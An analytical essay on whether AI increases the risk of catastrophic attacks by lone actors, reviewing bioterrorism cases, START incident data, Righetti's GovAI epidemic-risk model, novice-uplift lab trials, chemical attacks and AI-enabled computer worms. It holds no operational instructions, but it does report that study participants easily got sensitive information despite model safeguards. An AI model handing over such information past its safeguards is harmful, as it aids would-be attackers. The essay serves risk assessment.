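Writers on AI often cite Aum as a warning about capability. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes Aum as having "limited expertise" and argues that similar groups could do far more damage with AI's help. This may be right, since a lack of skill was one reason Aum's biological programme failed. But the argument also depends on how many such groups exist. The researcher Rose Hadshar reviewed organisations that had pursued CBRN weapons since 1970 and asked which would have tried to cause a pandemic if it had been feasible. She found one strong candidate, Aum, and six doubtful ones.

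### Al-Qaeda, ISIS and the anthrax letters

Al-Qaeda and ISIS both wanted to kill large numbers of people and had scientists working on unconventional weapons. But they had those scientists work on weapons that don't spread from person to person. A movement that claims to defend Muslims everywhere would have had trouble justifying a contagious disease that also killed Muslims.

Al-Qaeda also had a cheaper way to kill. Righetti cites figures of about $30 million for its yearly income and about $900,000 for the cost of the September 11 plot, both adjusted for inflation. Aum spent more than 60 times as much on its weapons programmes as al-Qaeda spent on that attack, which killed nearly 3,000 people. A group that cared only about the number of deaths would have had good reason to copy al-Qaeda.

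Bruce Ivins, the FBI's suspect in the 2001 anthrax letters to American politicians and journalists, was a microbiologist who studied anthrax. His suspected motive was to win political support for continuing his vaccine research. If that is correct, he didn't want mass death, and he used the weapon he knew best. The letters and Aum's programme are the only two known cases in which anyone outside a government tried to make and spread a biological weapon of this kind.

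An analyst who looked only for dangerous ideologies would have missed Ivins. Binder concludes that sophisticated biological plots are extremely rare and that the known ones involved criminals with inside access. Such insiders are few, but they have already overcome most of the technical barriers, so a small change in how many of them turn to violence could matter more than a large change among untrained extremists.

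### What the databases count

Righetti used a slightly earlier version of START's database, with 581 attempts by terrorists to obtain a CBRN weapon. Of these, 263 (45 per cent) succeeded, but success here means obtaining the weapon, which may be quite crude. The rate was lower for individuals (26 per cent) and for biological agents (20 per cent). These rates are probably too high, because a plotter who obtains a weapon is more likely to come to public notice than one who fails.

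Binder's newer version lists 593 events, of which 284 were attacks or attempted attacks. Those attacks killed at least 546 people in 35 years, or about 16 a year. Events have been rare lately, and 2017 was the last year with more than ten. An earlier count, in START's *Profiles of Incidents Involving CBRN and Non-state Actors (POICN) Database*, had reached 517 by 2016, so researchers have added only 76 since then, and some of those are older cases they had missed.

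The database has large gaps because it draws only on public sources and so depends on what governments disclose. China reported 22 events by a single group in 1998 and only two events in the rest of the period, which probably reflects a decision about publicity more than a wave of terrorism. The United States accounts for 21 per cent of all events, perhaps partly because its courts publish so much.

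The other gap is in motive. START's *Violent Non-State Actor Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear (CBRN) Data Portal* describes its events as ideologically motivated, so it mostly omits purely criminal cases. START has begun a separate list of criminal cases, with 71 events and at least 64 deaths so far, mainly from 2014 to 2023. START's records of individual attackers include 12 people who acted alone and killed five or more victims each, 203 in total. All 12 had criminal motives, and hardly any seem to have had an advanced education.

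### Chemical attacks as a separate category

Most CBRN terrorism is chemical. *Terrorism-Related Chemical, Biological, Radiation, and Nuclear Attacks* searched the Global Terrorism Database, START's broader list of all kinds of terrorist attacks, from 1970 to 2018 and found 390 CBRN attacks, of which 347 were chemical and 31 biological. The chemical attacks caused 921 of the 930 deaths, an average of two to three per attack. Aum's subway attack was far deadlier than a typical one.

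Attackers have weaker reasons to avoid chemical weapons than biological ones. The harm stays near the place of release, so attackers can choose their victims much as they would with a bomb, with little risk of harming their own families. Binder's data include about seven chemical attacks and attempts a year. At least 43 per cent of all the CBRN attacks happened during an insurgency, and every one since 2021 took place in Ukraine or Russia. Wars may therefore affect the number of chemical attacks more than any new technology does.

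Combining chemical and biological cases can lead a modeller to badly overestimate how often people attempt attacks with contagious weapons. START's 593 events come to 17 a year, but only 22 per cent involved a biological agent, and about half of those involved a toxin, a poison that can't spread from person to person. That leaves roughly 65 events, or fewer than two a year. Using 17 as the annual attempt rate for contagious weapons would overstate it ninefold, and some of the remaining plotters may not have wanted an epidemic. START has recorded no biological attack with anything other than a toxin since 2011.

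### Estimating the radicalization rate

Righetti estimates how many people would begin a serious attempt to cause an epidemic, defined as an outbreak that kills more than 10,000 people. No terrorist has ever caused one, so the estimate relies on four kinds of indirect evidence.

| Evidence | Main comparison | Attempts per million people per year |
|---|---|---|
| Past CBRN cases | 13 cases since 1993 of individuals who sought biological agents other than toxins | About 0.01 for science graduates |
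| Other rare violence | Plots to assassinate US presidents | About 0.1 |
| Extreme beliefs | Number of believers, and how often extremists act | More than 0.00002 to 0.01 |
| Forecasts | Survey of 46 biosecurity experts and 22 forecasters with strong records | Less than 1 to 100 for biology PhDs, less than 0.01 to 100 for science graduates |

About half of the 13 people in past cases seem to have had a degree, and the world has roughly 21 million science graduates who could be relevant. Six or seven graduates over 30 years is about one per 100 million graduates per year. Righetti suspects that many plots are missing from the records, but also that few of the recorded plotters would have wanted an epidemic. He assumes that these two errors roughly cancel out.

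Righetti's estimate from beliefs starts by comparing the size of online communities devoted to misanthropy, apocalypse and radical ecology with that of mainstream groups that pollsters have measured. The median estimate is that 330,000 American adults hold a relevant belief and 27,000 hold an extreme version of it. Righetti uses jihadists, the far right and environmental activists to estimate that between 1 in 600,000 and 1 in 6,000 extremists acts violently in a given year, and assumes that between 10 and 50 per cent of those who act would try to cause a pandemic. The result is one attempt by an American about every ten years. Righetti treats this as a lower bound because some attackers have no ideology, or adopt one to justify what they already wanted to do.

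Righetti gives the forecasts less weight because some seem absurdly high. Two people's forecasts imply that 1 person in 1,000 would make an attempt. Even the typical forecasts imply more than one attempt a year by the world's roughly 150,000 biology PhDs with laboratory training, and about two more a year by science graduates.

Combining all this, Righetti estimates 0.3 attempts per million people per year for biology PhDs, 0.03 for science graduates and 0.01 for everyone else. PhDs get the highest rate because they are more likely to think of such a weapon and to believe they could make one. The true rates for PhDs and science graduates could be ten times higher or lower, and the rate for everyone else could be 30 times higher or about three times lower. At the central estimates, one of the 150,000 biology PhDs would begin an attempt about every 22 years.

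These central figures may be too high. The table's rate of about 0.1 assassination plots per million people per year comes from Righetti's main text, which gives 32 plots per 400 million people per year. But the 32 plots took place over nearly 80 years, in a country with an average of about 175 million adults, so the rate is about 1 in 400 million per year, or 0.0025 per million, as in Righetti's own appendix. The appendix's overall best guess for the radicalization rate is 1 in a billion, a thirtieth of the main text's figure for science graduates.

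The main figures also imply more attempts than the public record shows. Righetti's model includes 20 million science graduates and 200 million other people. If the stated rates apply to everyone in each group, including people with no chance of success, about 2.6 people a year would spend at least a month trying to cause an epidemic. START lists fewer than two events a year involving any biological agent other than a toxin, and many of the people behind those events did not want to cause an epidemic. The figures can be right only if most attempts never become public.

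### Plots that nobody records

Quite possibly, most attempts leave no trace. Someone who works alone for six weeks and gives up may never come to anyone's attention. When the police stop a plot, they may charge the suspect with a different crime or keep the details quiet. American state and local police don't have to report such cases to the federal government.

Ricin, a toxin, suggests how many cases public records could miss. Righetti found about eight public cases in the United States this century, or roughly one every three years. Some experts told Righetti that more than ten people a year actually intend to use it, over 30 times the public figure. If the records missed cases involving contagious weapons to the same extent, the estimate from past cases would rise from 0.01 to 0.3 per million.

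I would not multiply by 30, though, because ricin is a poor guide to interest in pandemics.

One agent was involved in more than two-thirds of the biological events in START's list of criminal cases, and many people who seek it want to poison one particular person. The experts were also talking about intentions, and more people intend an attack than spend a month working seriously on one.

### Waves of terrorism

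Attacks are also spread unevenly over time, which an average rate doesn't show. Binder finds three main surges in CBRN attacks, caused by Aum in the early 1990s, al-Qaeda in Iraq in 2007 and ISIS from 2014 to 2017. Jihadist attacks of all kinds in the West rose from fewer than 5 a year to more than 15 during the 2010s, and people with no personal link to a terrorist group carried out half of them.

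Suppose there are three serious attempts in 30 years, all within the same three years. The average is one every ten years, but a modeller who looked only at the busy period would expect one a year, and one who looked only at the other 27 would expect none. With so few cases, nobody can tell which kind of period has just begun. Publicity could start a new wave, since some studies suggest that news coverage of suicides and mass shootings leads to imitation.

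The motives behind ordinary terrorism are already changing. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Online Radicalization and the Nexus to Violence in the US* links two-thirds of the deaths in the American attacks and plots it recorded in 2024 to people from communities that promote nihilistic views. Their main motive was a disregard for human life and a wish to see people harmed. Only a third of the incidents fitted a defined ideology. Nihilists have no community to protect, so the risk of killing their own side would hardly deter them. But many of these attackers were juveniles, who are unlikely to have much scientific training.

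### Lack of desire or lack of means

How many attempts AI adds depends on whether they have been rare for lack of desire or because people expect to fail.

Righetti compares someone who expects a year of work to give a 1 per cent chance of success with someone who expects three months of work to give a 20 per cent chance. On average, the first would need 100 years of work per success and the second 15 months. This resembles the cybercriminal's break-even condition, with time in place of money. A mass-casualty attacker doesn't need to make a profit but may still be unwilling to spend a year on an attempt that will probably fail.

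In a hypothetical example, 0.3 people per million would attempt an attack each year if success looked easy, but the difficulty deters nine in ten of them, so the observed rate is 0.03. If AI convinced half of the deterred people that they could succeed, the rate would rise to 0.165, more than five times as high, without any change in people's motives. Righetti's assumption that the rate would at most double would hold in this example only if AI convinced no more than one in nine of the deterred people.

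Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, also judge it likely that AI help with planning will increase attempts at catastrophic terrorism, because it gives people who work alone guidance they would otherwise need accomplices for. They are moderately confident that the attempt rate will rise but make no claim about how much.

Airline pilots offer a rough idea of how many people would kill on a large scale if they had the means. A pilot can kill everyone on board within minutes and without learning any new skill. Righetti counts six murder-suicide attempts by commercial pilots between 1970 and 2024, or about 0.3 per million pilots per year. Airlines screen their pilots, so the rate in the general population might be higher. But most of these pilots probably wanted to die more than they wanted to kill, and Righetti thinks the wish to cause an epidemic is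 at least ten times rarer. If so, fewer than 0.03 people per million would try each year even if it were easy, and the difficulty of an attack has been stopping very few people.

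## How AI changes the risk from a few determined attackers

AI could make a catastrophic attack more likely even if nobody becomes more violent. Very few people want to cause an epidemic, and only a small share of the population has the skills to do it, so one person rarely has both the motive and the skills. If AI gives many more people the skills, they may include a few who already have the motive.

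### The overlap between ability and intent

The number of people both able and willing to carry out an attack depends on whether skilled people are more or less likely than others to want one. Righetti's bioterrorism model covers about 220 million people who could afford an attempt. Multiplying its central estimates gives about 152,000 people (1 in 1,450) who could currently carry out an attack, and about 2.6 people a year who would begin one. If ability and intent were unrelated, someone capable of succeeding would try about once every 550 years. But Righetti assumes that biology PhDs are 10 to 30 times as likely to try as less specialised people, which shortens the interval to about 115 years.

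Training might screen out dangerous people. Someone who has spent ten years becoming a virologist has a career to lose and colleagues who might notice something wrong. If training does have this effect, AI would be especially risky because it would let dangerous people gain the skills without going through the screening.

AI matters less for people who already have both the skill and the motive. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* therefore treats insiders as a separate problem. Insiders can get past the checks and monitoring that stop outsiders, and an AI model's refusal to answer their questions hinders them less.

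### Righetti's calculation

Righetti's report, published by the research institute GovAI, considers lone attackers, meaning one to five people whom no state or terrorist organisation directs. Aum Shinrikyo was too large to count. The model estimates how likely such attackers are to cause an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people:

**yearly chance of an epidemic = people with enough money × share able to do the laboratory work × share able to overcome other obstacles × share who try in a given year × chance that an attack causes an epidemic**

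The other obstacles include avoiding the police. Righetti compares the present with a future in which AI passes two tests. In a laboratory trial, it raises the share of science graduates who can complete a demanding task within three months by 10 percentage points. It also helps graduates write attack plans that a panel of national security judges considers satisfactory. These are the estimates in the report's executive summary, before any new safeguards:

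| | Biology PhDs | Science graduates | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with enough money | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Able to do the laboratory work, without AI | 20% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Able to do the laboratory work, with AI | 40% | 11% | 1% |
| Able to overcome other obstacles | 67% | 33% | 33% |
| Would try in a given year, without AI | 0.3 per million | 0.03 per million | 0.01 per million |
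| Would try in a given year, with AI | 0.3 per million | 0.06 per million | 0.02 per million |
| Chance that an attack causes an epidemic | 20% | 20% | 20% |

The summary labels the fourth row as the share of people who would be "caught or otherwise stopped", but the calculation uses it as a success rate. Righetti leaves this row unchanged when AI improves. Better plans should help attackers, but the people AI newly enables would probably be less competent than those who don't need it, and he assumes these effects cancel out.

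Righetti estimates that AI would raise the number of people able to carry out an attack from 89,000 to 981,000, and the yearly chance of an epidemic from 0.15 to 1.05 per cent. At those rates, an epidemic would occur on average every 670 years without AI and every 95 years with it. The 90 per cent range for the yearly chance with AI is 0.15 to 13 per cent.

These results come from simulations that draw each input from a range, so multiplying the central estimates gives slightly different answers. The simpler calculation makes it easier to separate the effect of ability from the effect of willingness:

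| | People able to attack | Yearly chance of an epidemic |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 152,000 | 0.17% |
| AI increases only willingness | 152,000 | 0.23% |
| AI increases only ability | 1.43 million | 0.8% |
| AI increases both | 1.43 million | 1.4% |

Righetti puts the expected toll at 2,000 deaths a year without AI and 14,000 with it. Both figures are medians from simulations, and a median gives little weight to the worst outcomes. Multiplying the 1.05 per cent chance by Righetti's estimate of 2.5 million deaths per epidemic gives about 26,000 a year. Someone deciding how much to spend on prevention should use an average, so 14,000 is probably too low even if all the inputs are right.

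### Why the risk grows more slowly than the number of able people

In the published results, eleven times as many people could carry out an attack, but the chance of an epidemic rises only sevenfold. That rise depends partly on assuming that willingness doubles among people without a biology PhD. In the simpler calculation, when only ability changes, the number of able people rises 9.4-fold and the risk rises 4.7-fold.

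The risk grows more slowly than the number of people able to attack, because most of the people AI enables are unlikely to attack anyone. Without AI, biology PhDs are 13 per cent of those able to attack but account for 70 per cent of the risk, because Righetti considers them much more likely to try. AI doubles the number of PhDs able to attack, adding about 20,000. It also adds 660,000 graduates, who are a tenth as likely as the PhDs to try, and 594,000 other people, who are a thirtieth as likely. As a result, the average person able to attack is half as likely to do so as before.

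This result depends heavily on the estimate of how likely PhDs are to attempt an attack, which rests on little evidence. If PhDs were no more likely to try than science graduates, the ability AI adds would multiply the risk by nine, though from only 0.06 per cent a year.

Righetti also varied the estimates for science graduates alone. Raising their laboratory success rate to 10 per cent left expected deaths below 10,000 a year, and raising their attempt rate to one per million people left them below 33,000. Raising both together took expected deaths above 100,000. Adding up the effects of the two separate changes would therefore greatly underestimate the danger.

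### What novices have achieved with AI

Righetti's scenario is hypothetical, and the best evidence on whether current AI comes close to it is from laboratory trials. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), of which Righetti was a senior author, reports the largest public trial. In it, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt five tasks that stood in for the skills of concern. The researchers randomly assigned half of them to use only the internet and the other half to use the internet plus the leading AI models of mid-2025, with some safety filters switched off. Nobody taught the participants how to do the tasks.

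Five of the 76 people in the internet group (6.6 per cent) completed the three core tasks, as did four of the 77 in the AI group (5.2 per cent). With so few successes, the trial can't rule out a large effect. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the AI group's success rate runs from about a quarter of the internet group's rate to 2.6 times it. At the upper end, 17 per cent of the AI group would succeed, a gain just over Righetti's 10-point threshold.

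The AI group did get further, with a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. An analysis that pooled all five tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, but the data were compatible with anything from a small decrease to a 2.6-fold increase. The researchers added this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the comparison they had planned.

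Righetti writes in a post for METR (2026), a research organisation that studies AI capabilities, that the result surprised most experts and forecasters, and that several lowered their risk estimates. But the trial suggests that novices may be more capable without AI than Righetti assumed. If 6.6 per cent of science graduates could do the laboratory work unaided, instead of 1 per cent, the yearly chance of an epidemic without AI would be 0.4 instead of 0.17 per cent. The 0.4 per cent figure is probably too high, since the participants had a fully equipped laboratory and the tasks were only stand-ins for a real attempt.

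Newer AI models might help more. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined the participants' notebooks and conversations and found that wrong advice from AI explained some of the failures that had looked like a lack of practical skill. In one task, 60 members of the AI group got as far as requesting materials, but only 29 used an approach that could have worked, and 12 of those (41 per cent) succeeded. If AI had given all 60 a workable approach and the same share had succeeded, there would have been about 25 successes. This estimate may be too high, because people who found the right approach were probably also better at laboratory work. But the models of 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants in 2025.

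*The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues more generally that biosecurity professionals rely too much on attackers' lack of laboratory experience. The trial gives this view some support, since a few complete beginners finished the core tasks without AI or a teacher, but most did not, even with a laboratory provided.

AI helps novices much more with work they can do on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The novices with AI beat experts on three of the four tests with expert scores. The AI models often did better alone than with a novice using them, which suggests that people with more practice could get better results from them. About 90 per cent of participants reported little difficulty getting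 sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

People with basic university training may gain more from AI than complete beginners, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. This would matter a great deal in Righetti's model, where science graduates account for 63 per cent of the risk once AI has increased both ability and willingness. Hong and colleagues found no sign that prior experience changed how much AI helped, but they could test this on only one task, and nearly all their participants were novices.

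Developers' own trials are usually much smaller. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes one in which novices had five hours to write a plan using either the company's new model or a rival's. Reflection concluded that neither model gave material help, but acknowledged that the result was not statistically significant. The trial compared two AI models, so even a clear tie would not have shown whether either was better than an ordinary search engine. Reflection has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

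In the METR post, Righetti recommends running large trials about twice a year, because developers often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. Four new frontier models came out during the 2025 trial. Righetti considers that trial's $1.9 million cost less of an obstacle than finding people who can run one.

### How a shorter task keeps more plotters going

The trials measure what people can do if they keep working, but many real plotters give up. Righetti therefore estimates a perseverance rate, the share of would-be attackers still working on a plot after a given time. Of those who put in at least a month, he estimates the following shares would continue:

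| Time spent on the plot | Share still working |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 32% |
| 6 months | 16% |
| 12 months | 8% |
| 24 months | 4% |

The share halves whenever the time doubles. Righetti based these figures on past terrorist plots, records of how lone attackers prepared, and a survey of experts and forecasters. As a rough check, he also looked at how long people keep up diets, New Year's resolutions and gym memberships.

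If AI cut the time needed from twelve months to three, 32 per cent of plotters would last long enough to finish, instead of 8 per cent. Four times as many attempts would be completed, even if no more people started one. Multiplying Righetti's results by four would count perseverance twice, however, because his laboratory success rates already take it into account.

Currently, most of the danger comes from the few would-be attackers who persist. The median forecast in the survey gave a science graduate a 0.8 per cent chance of succeeding at the laboratory work after three months and a 7 per cent chance after a year. Combining these forecasts with the perseverance estimates, Righetti attributes 63 per cent of graduates' expected successes to people who would work for at least a year. Most would-be attackers would lose interest sooner, so AI would have to help people succeed within three to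 six months to raise the overall success rate substantially.

Trial participants are much less likely to drop out than plotters. In the study by Hong and colleagues, 84 per cent attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions over eight weeks. On Righetti's curve, only about half of plotters would still be working after two months, but his scenario still adds the full 10-point gain from a three-month trial to graduates' success rate. If only 32 per cent of plotters lasted three months, the gain would be closer to three points, and the yearly chance of an epidemic would be about 0.8 per cent instead of 1.4 per cent.

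AI might keep people from giving up, which would make the larger figure more plausible. In one of the trial's simpler tasks, participants with AI succeeded about six days sooner on average. A plotter who made quick progress at the start might keep going longer.

### Hope of success and publicity

Righetti doubles the radicalization rate for people without a biology PhD because some of them may try an attack once they know AI has improved their chances. No direct data support this judgement. The rise in attempts that Kempkey and colleagues expect also depends on violent groups and individuals getting access to sufficiently capable systems.

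Plotters' beliefs about AI could affect the number of attempts more than its actual abilities do. During the 2025 trial, people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while people who had it became less convinced that it did. Someone might therefore start a plot because of a chatbot's reputation, even though its advice can't help them finish. In Righetti's model, doubling willingness among non-specialists without changing anyone's ability raises the yearly chance of an epidemic only from 0.17 to 0.23 per cent. Most of the extra attempts would fail, but police would have more to investigate and some might still injure people.

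Publicity could also cause attempts to cluster. Righetti suggests that heavy news coverage of a newly discovered virus might prompt several people to act at once. If each attempt, including the imitations, inspired an average of 0.2 others, the total number of attempts would be 1 ÷ (1 − 0.2), or 1.25 times what it would have been without imitation. If each inspired 0.5 others, the total would double. A widely reported attack involving AI could inspire others even if it failed, because it might make such a weapon seem available to ordinary people.

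Covid-19 doesn't seem to have had this effect on ISIS or al-Qaeda, according to research that Righetti cites, though lone attackers might react differently.

### Easier weapons and extremists' use of chatbots

Righetti suspects that many plotters would abandon a biological weapon because they could use something easier, such as conventional explosives. AI could also make those easier weapons quicker to prepare. Suppose that it cuts the time needed for a biological attack from twelve months to six, and for a conventional one from two months to two weeks. The extra wait for a biological attack would fall from ten months to five and a half, making it more attractive to someone who minds the delay. But the biological attack would now take about twelve times as long as the conventional one, up from six times, so someone who wants to make several attacks would have more reason to choose the conventional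 weapon. Nobody knows which comparison would matter more to a real attacker.

The appeal of easier weapons also depends on how many people an attacker wants to kill. Explosives or a hijacked aircraft can kill a hundred people, but probably not hundreds of thousands. Conventional weapons are therefore likely to satisfy most terrorists, but not the few who want to cause an epidemic.

Righetti notes that some people whose ideologies might motivate them to start an epidemic have experimented with AI, and he cites the 2025 bombing of a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California. The bomber thought it was wrong to bring people into the world, one of the beliefs that worry biosecurity researchers, but he used a conventional weapon. According to investigators, he researched explosives with a chatbot.

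Kempkey and colleagues are moderately confident that AI will lead to more attempted attacks and improve attackers' chances of success. They base this mainly on documented plots involving AI. They are less sure that AI will make attacks deadlier, because it can help someone plan an attack but doesn't remove the physical difficulties of carrying it out.

The worrying biology cases that AI developers have disclosed involve scientists. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes five cases, published by Anthropic in September 2026, in which scientists were doing research that Anthropic considered risky. They had more of the relevant training than the Palm Springs bomber, but doing risky research doesn't mean that they wanted to hurt people.

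These few cases are weak evidence about how often extremists seek such help. A developer can see what people ask its own models, but not what they ask an open-weight model running on their own computers. And a person who asks a chatbot an alarming question may not intend to act on the answer.

Past cases may also be a poor guide to what attackers will do with better AI. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell et al., 2025) warns against inferring future risks only from experience. It discusses a RAND exercise in which researchers played terrorists planning a biological attack, and AI made little difference to their plans. It asks whether the same teams might later have settled on a deadlier weapon or found another way to use AI for mass harm. The exercise couldn't answer this because the organisers had chosen the type of weapon in advance.

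### What experts and forecasters expect

Six specialists and five superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting events, reviewed Righetti's model in March and April 2025. They gave their own estimates for each part of the calculation and then an overall judgement, which could differ from the model's result. These are the median overall judgements:

| | Righetti | All 11 reviewers | The six specialists |
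|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of an epidemic without AI | 0.15% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Yearly chance with AI | 1.05% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| Expected deaths per year without AI | 2,000 | 2,000 | 5,000 |
| Expected deaths per year with AI | 14,000 | 8,000 | 7,000 |

The specialists expected AI to triple the chance of an epidemic, while Righetti expected a sevenfold rise. One reason for the difference is that the specialists thought AI would increase the number of people able to attack from 75,000 to 350,000, a relative increase less than half as large as Righetti's.

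The similar medians support the model less than they seem to. The reviewers read a draft containing Righetti's estimates and reasoning before giving their own, so his numbers may have influenced them. They also disagreed a great deal. For some parts of the calculation, one reviewer's entire 90 per cent range lay outside another's. Their ranges typically spanned about a factor of ten for the number of people able to attack and about a factor of a thousand for expected deaths.

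The specialists and superforecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's larger survey, which Righetti also used for the radicalization rate, answered without seeing his estimates. Their typical estimates of perseverance were close to his, though somewhat lower for long plots. They expected about 35 per cent of plotters to last three months and 5 per cent to last a year. But their estimates of a novice's chance of succeeding in the laboratory differed from one another by several orders of magnitude. They were also split into two camps over whether an attacker could already obtain something capable of causing an epidemic. A median is not very informative when opinion is this divided, and Righetti gave those answers little weight.

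The laboratory trial is another reason for caution, since AI helped less than most experts and forecasters expected. A new trial with later models might come closer to their predictions, because Rodriguez and colleagues found that AI advice on the tasks they studied became much more accurate between mid-2025 and 2026.

### How far the argument applies to chemical weapons

AI could also give would-be chemical attackers skills they lack. But chemical attacks are already more common than biological ones, which suggests that a larger share of the people who want to carry one out are able to. If so, a smaller share need AI's help. The perseverance argument still applies, since a plotter who can finish sooner is less likely to give up. Would-be chemical attackers are probably more tempted to use explosives instead than people who want to start an epidemic, because a typical chemical attack kills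 no more people than a bomb.

Righetti's estimates of harm don't apply to chemical attacks, because poison doesn't spread from one victim to the next. There are about seven chemical attacks and attempts a year, with an average of two to three deaths each, or roughly 20 deaths a year. If AI doubled both the number of attacks and the average death toll, it would add about 60 deaths a year, compared with the 12,000 in Righetti's scenario for lone attackers and epidemics.

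A capable group such as Aum might still do much more damage than the average, and Righetti's model leaves out groups of that size. An estimate for chemical weapons would need to account for such groups separately, because they can divide the work among specialists and may persist for years after a lone attacker would have given up.

There is also much less evidence about whether AI helps with chemical weapons. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares trials with human participants since 2023, and nearly all of them concern biology. One exception is a 2024 Anthropic trial with 30 experts, which covered a mix of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear questions. It found no significant benefit from Claude 3, a model now several generations old.

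## Attackers who fit neither type

Some attackers want neither money nor mass death, and others do harm that you wouldn't expect from their motive. For example, a government may rob banks, and a ransomware gang may cause deaths without gaining anything from them.

### WannaCry and NotPetya

A worm is malicious software that copies itself from one computer to the next, so the attacker doesn't have to break into each one separately. In May 2017 North Korea released WannaCry, a worm that encrypted files and demanded a ransom. A month later Russia released NotPetya to damage Ukraine. NotPetya also displayed a ransom demand, but victims could not recover their files by paying.

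*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) estimates that WannaCry did $1 billion to $4 billion of damage. The attackers' bitcoin addresses received about $250,000, so even the lowest estimate implies $4,000 of damage for every dollar paid. The attackers received so little partly because mistakes in the code kept them from matching payments to computers. A researcher also found a kill switch that stopped most of the damage after about seven hours.

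A better-made worm would probably still earn little compared with the damage it did. The insurer Lloyd's has modelled a ransomware worm that encrypts about 30 million computers. The world economy loses $85 billion in that scenario, and only about $1 billion of that is extortion losses.

NotPetya did roughly $10 billion of damage, much of it to companies outside Ukraine, including some in Russia. The attackers' aim was therefore as poor a predictor of the damage as their income. For both worms, a simple model would be most wrong about damage per success.

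Both worms relied on hacking tools that the US National Security Agency had developed and that a group called the Shadow Brokers leaked in April 2017. The leak made these very expensive tools free to everyone. Two governments used them within about two months, but none of the far more numerous criminal gangs and hobbyists released a major worm with them. They had little time to try, because most users would have installed the fix within about three months.

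Gangs also have good reasons to avoid worms. A worm can infect computers in the gang's own country, produces more victims than the gang can negotiate with, and attracts attention. The Ukrainian criminals behind Conficker, a 2008 worm that infected about 10 million computers, never used it for a major attack because too many people were watching.

### Hobbyists, hacktivists and terrorists

Before 2005, individual hackers regularly released worms that infected thousands or millions of computers. Halstead and Righetti examined the motives behind 17 major worms released between 1998 and 2023. Only about a quarter were clearly meant to make money. Other worm writers seem to have wanted to cause destruction or show off their skill.

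Software companies then improved email filtering and began issuing regular security updates, and the hobbyists' major worms stopped. Malware also became harder to write. According to one study, the average effort needed to write a piece of malware rose from about one month of work to ten months between 2000 and 2018.

These attackers had no break-even value, yet difficulty strongly affected how many attacks they made. Supply can therefore be highly elastic without a profit motive, but only if many people would like to attack and are held back mainly by difficulty. There may be a million hobbyist hackers, so even if only a tiny fraction were willing to attack, that would be several people. If AI made worms easy again, it would mainly increase the number of attackers.

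Hacktivists, who attack computers for a political cause, usually want publicity. Europol estimated in 2025 that the pro-Russian group NoName057(16) had about 4,000 supporters, some of whom it paid in cryptocurrency. They flood websites with traffic until the sites stop working, which seldom does lasting damage. The group already gives its supporters the software, so making these attacks easier would probably attract few new members. AI could matter more by helping them attempt attacks that do more damage when they succeed.

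Terrorists have done little in cyberspace. No terrorist group is known to have released a major worm. Halstead and Righetti think a group probably would have claimed credit for one, but they are unsure whether any group had the necessary skill at the time. It is therefore unclear from the record whether terrorists lack the ability or the interest, which is also the main uncertainty about biological attacks. In the best-known case, from 2015, a hacker gave the Islamic State the details of about 1,300 American soldiers and officials, and the group published them as a list of people to kill, using the hack to encourage physical violence.

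### GovAI's model of AI-enabled worms

Halstead and Righetti, both at GovAI, estimate how much more damage worms would do if AI removed the hardest step in making one. They identify that step as developing an "elite exploit", a tool that can take control of more than 10 million computers without their users clicking on anything. Developing one plausibly costs between $100,000 and $10 million. They give a professional hacker working alone a 0.1 per cent chance of developing one within a year, but an 8 per cent chance of completing all the other steps.

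Their model uses five classes of attacker, based on RAND's levels of operational capacity. For each class:

**yearly chance of an attack = chance that the class is able × chance that at least one member is willing**

If the results for the five classes are p₁ to p₅, the chance that at least one class attacks is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)(1 − p₅). Multiplying this by the damage from a major worm gives the expected damage. The model covers only the first major worm, because that attack might lead to better defences or inspire imitators.

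The authors also surveyed cybersecurity experts and superforecasters. These are the central estimates of the chance that at least one member of each class would release a data-damaging worm in a given year if able to:

| Class of attacker | Rough number | Authors | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyists working alone | 1 million | 99% | 90% | 99% |
| Professionals working alone | 10,000 to 100,000 | 85% | 85% | 99% |
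| Teams of ten, such as crime groups | 100 to 1,000 | 4% | 60% | 90% |
| Teams of 100, such as North Korea's | 10 to 50 | 4% | 57% | 18% |
| Teams of 1,000 in the most capable states | 5 | 3% | 35% | 5% |

Multiplying the paper's central estimates gives about a 4 per cent chance of a major worm each year without better AI. Nearly all of that risk comes from states, because the individuals who are willing to launch a worm lack the ability.

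The paper then supposes that AI lets a quarter of moderately skilled hackers develop an elite exploit with three months of full-time work, and that anyone can download the AI model without safeguards. If this changed only the professionals' ability to develop exploits, it would add about 1.7 percentage points to the yearly chance of an attack (25 per cent × 8 per cent × 85 per cent). The full model, which also lets AI help other classes of attacker, estimates the added damage at roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year. Attackers' willingness stays the same throughout, so all the extra attacks come from greater ability.

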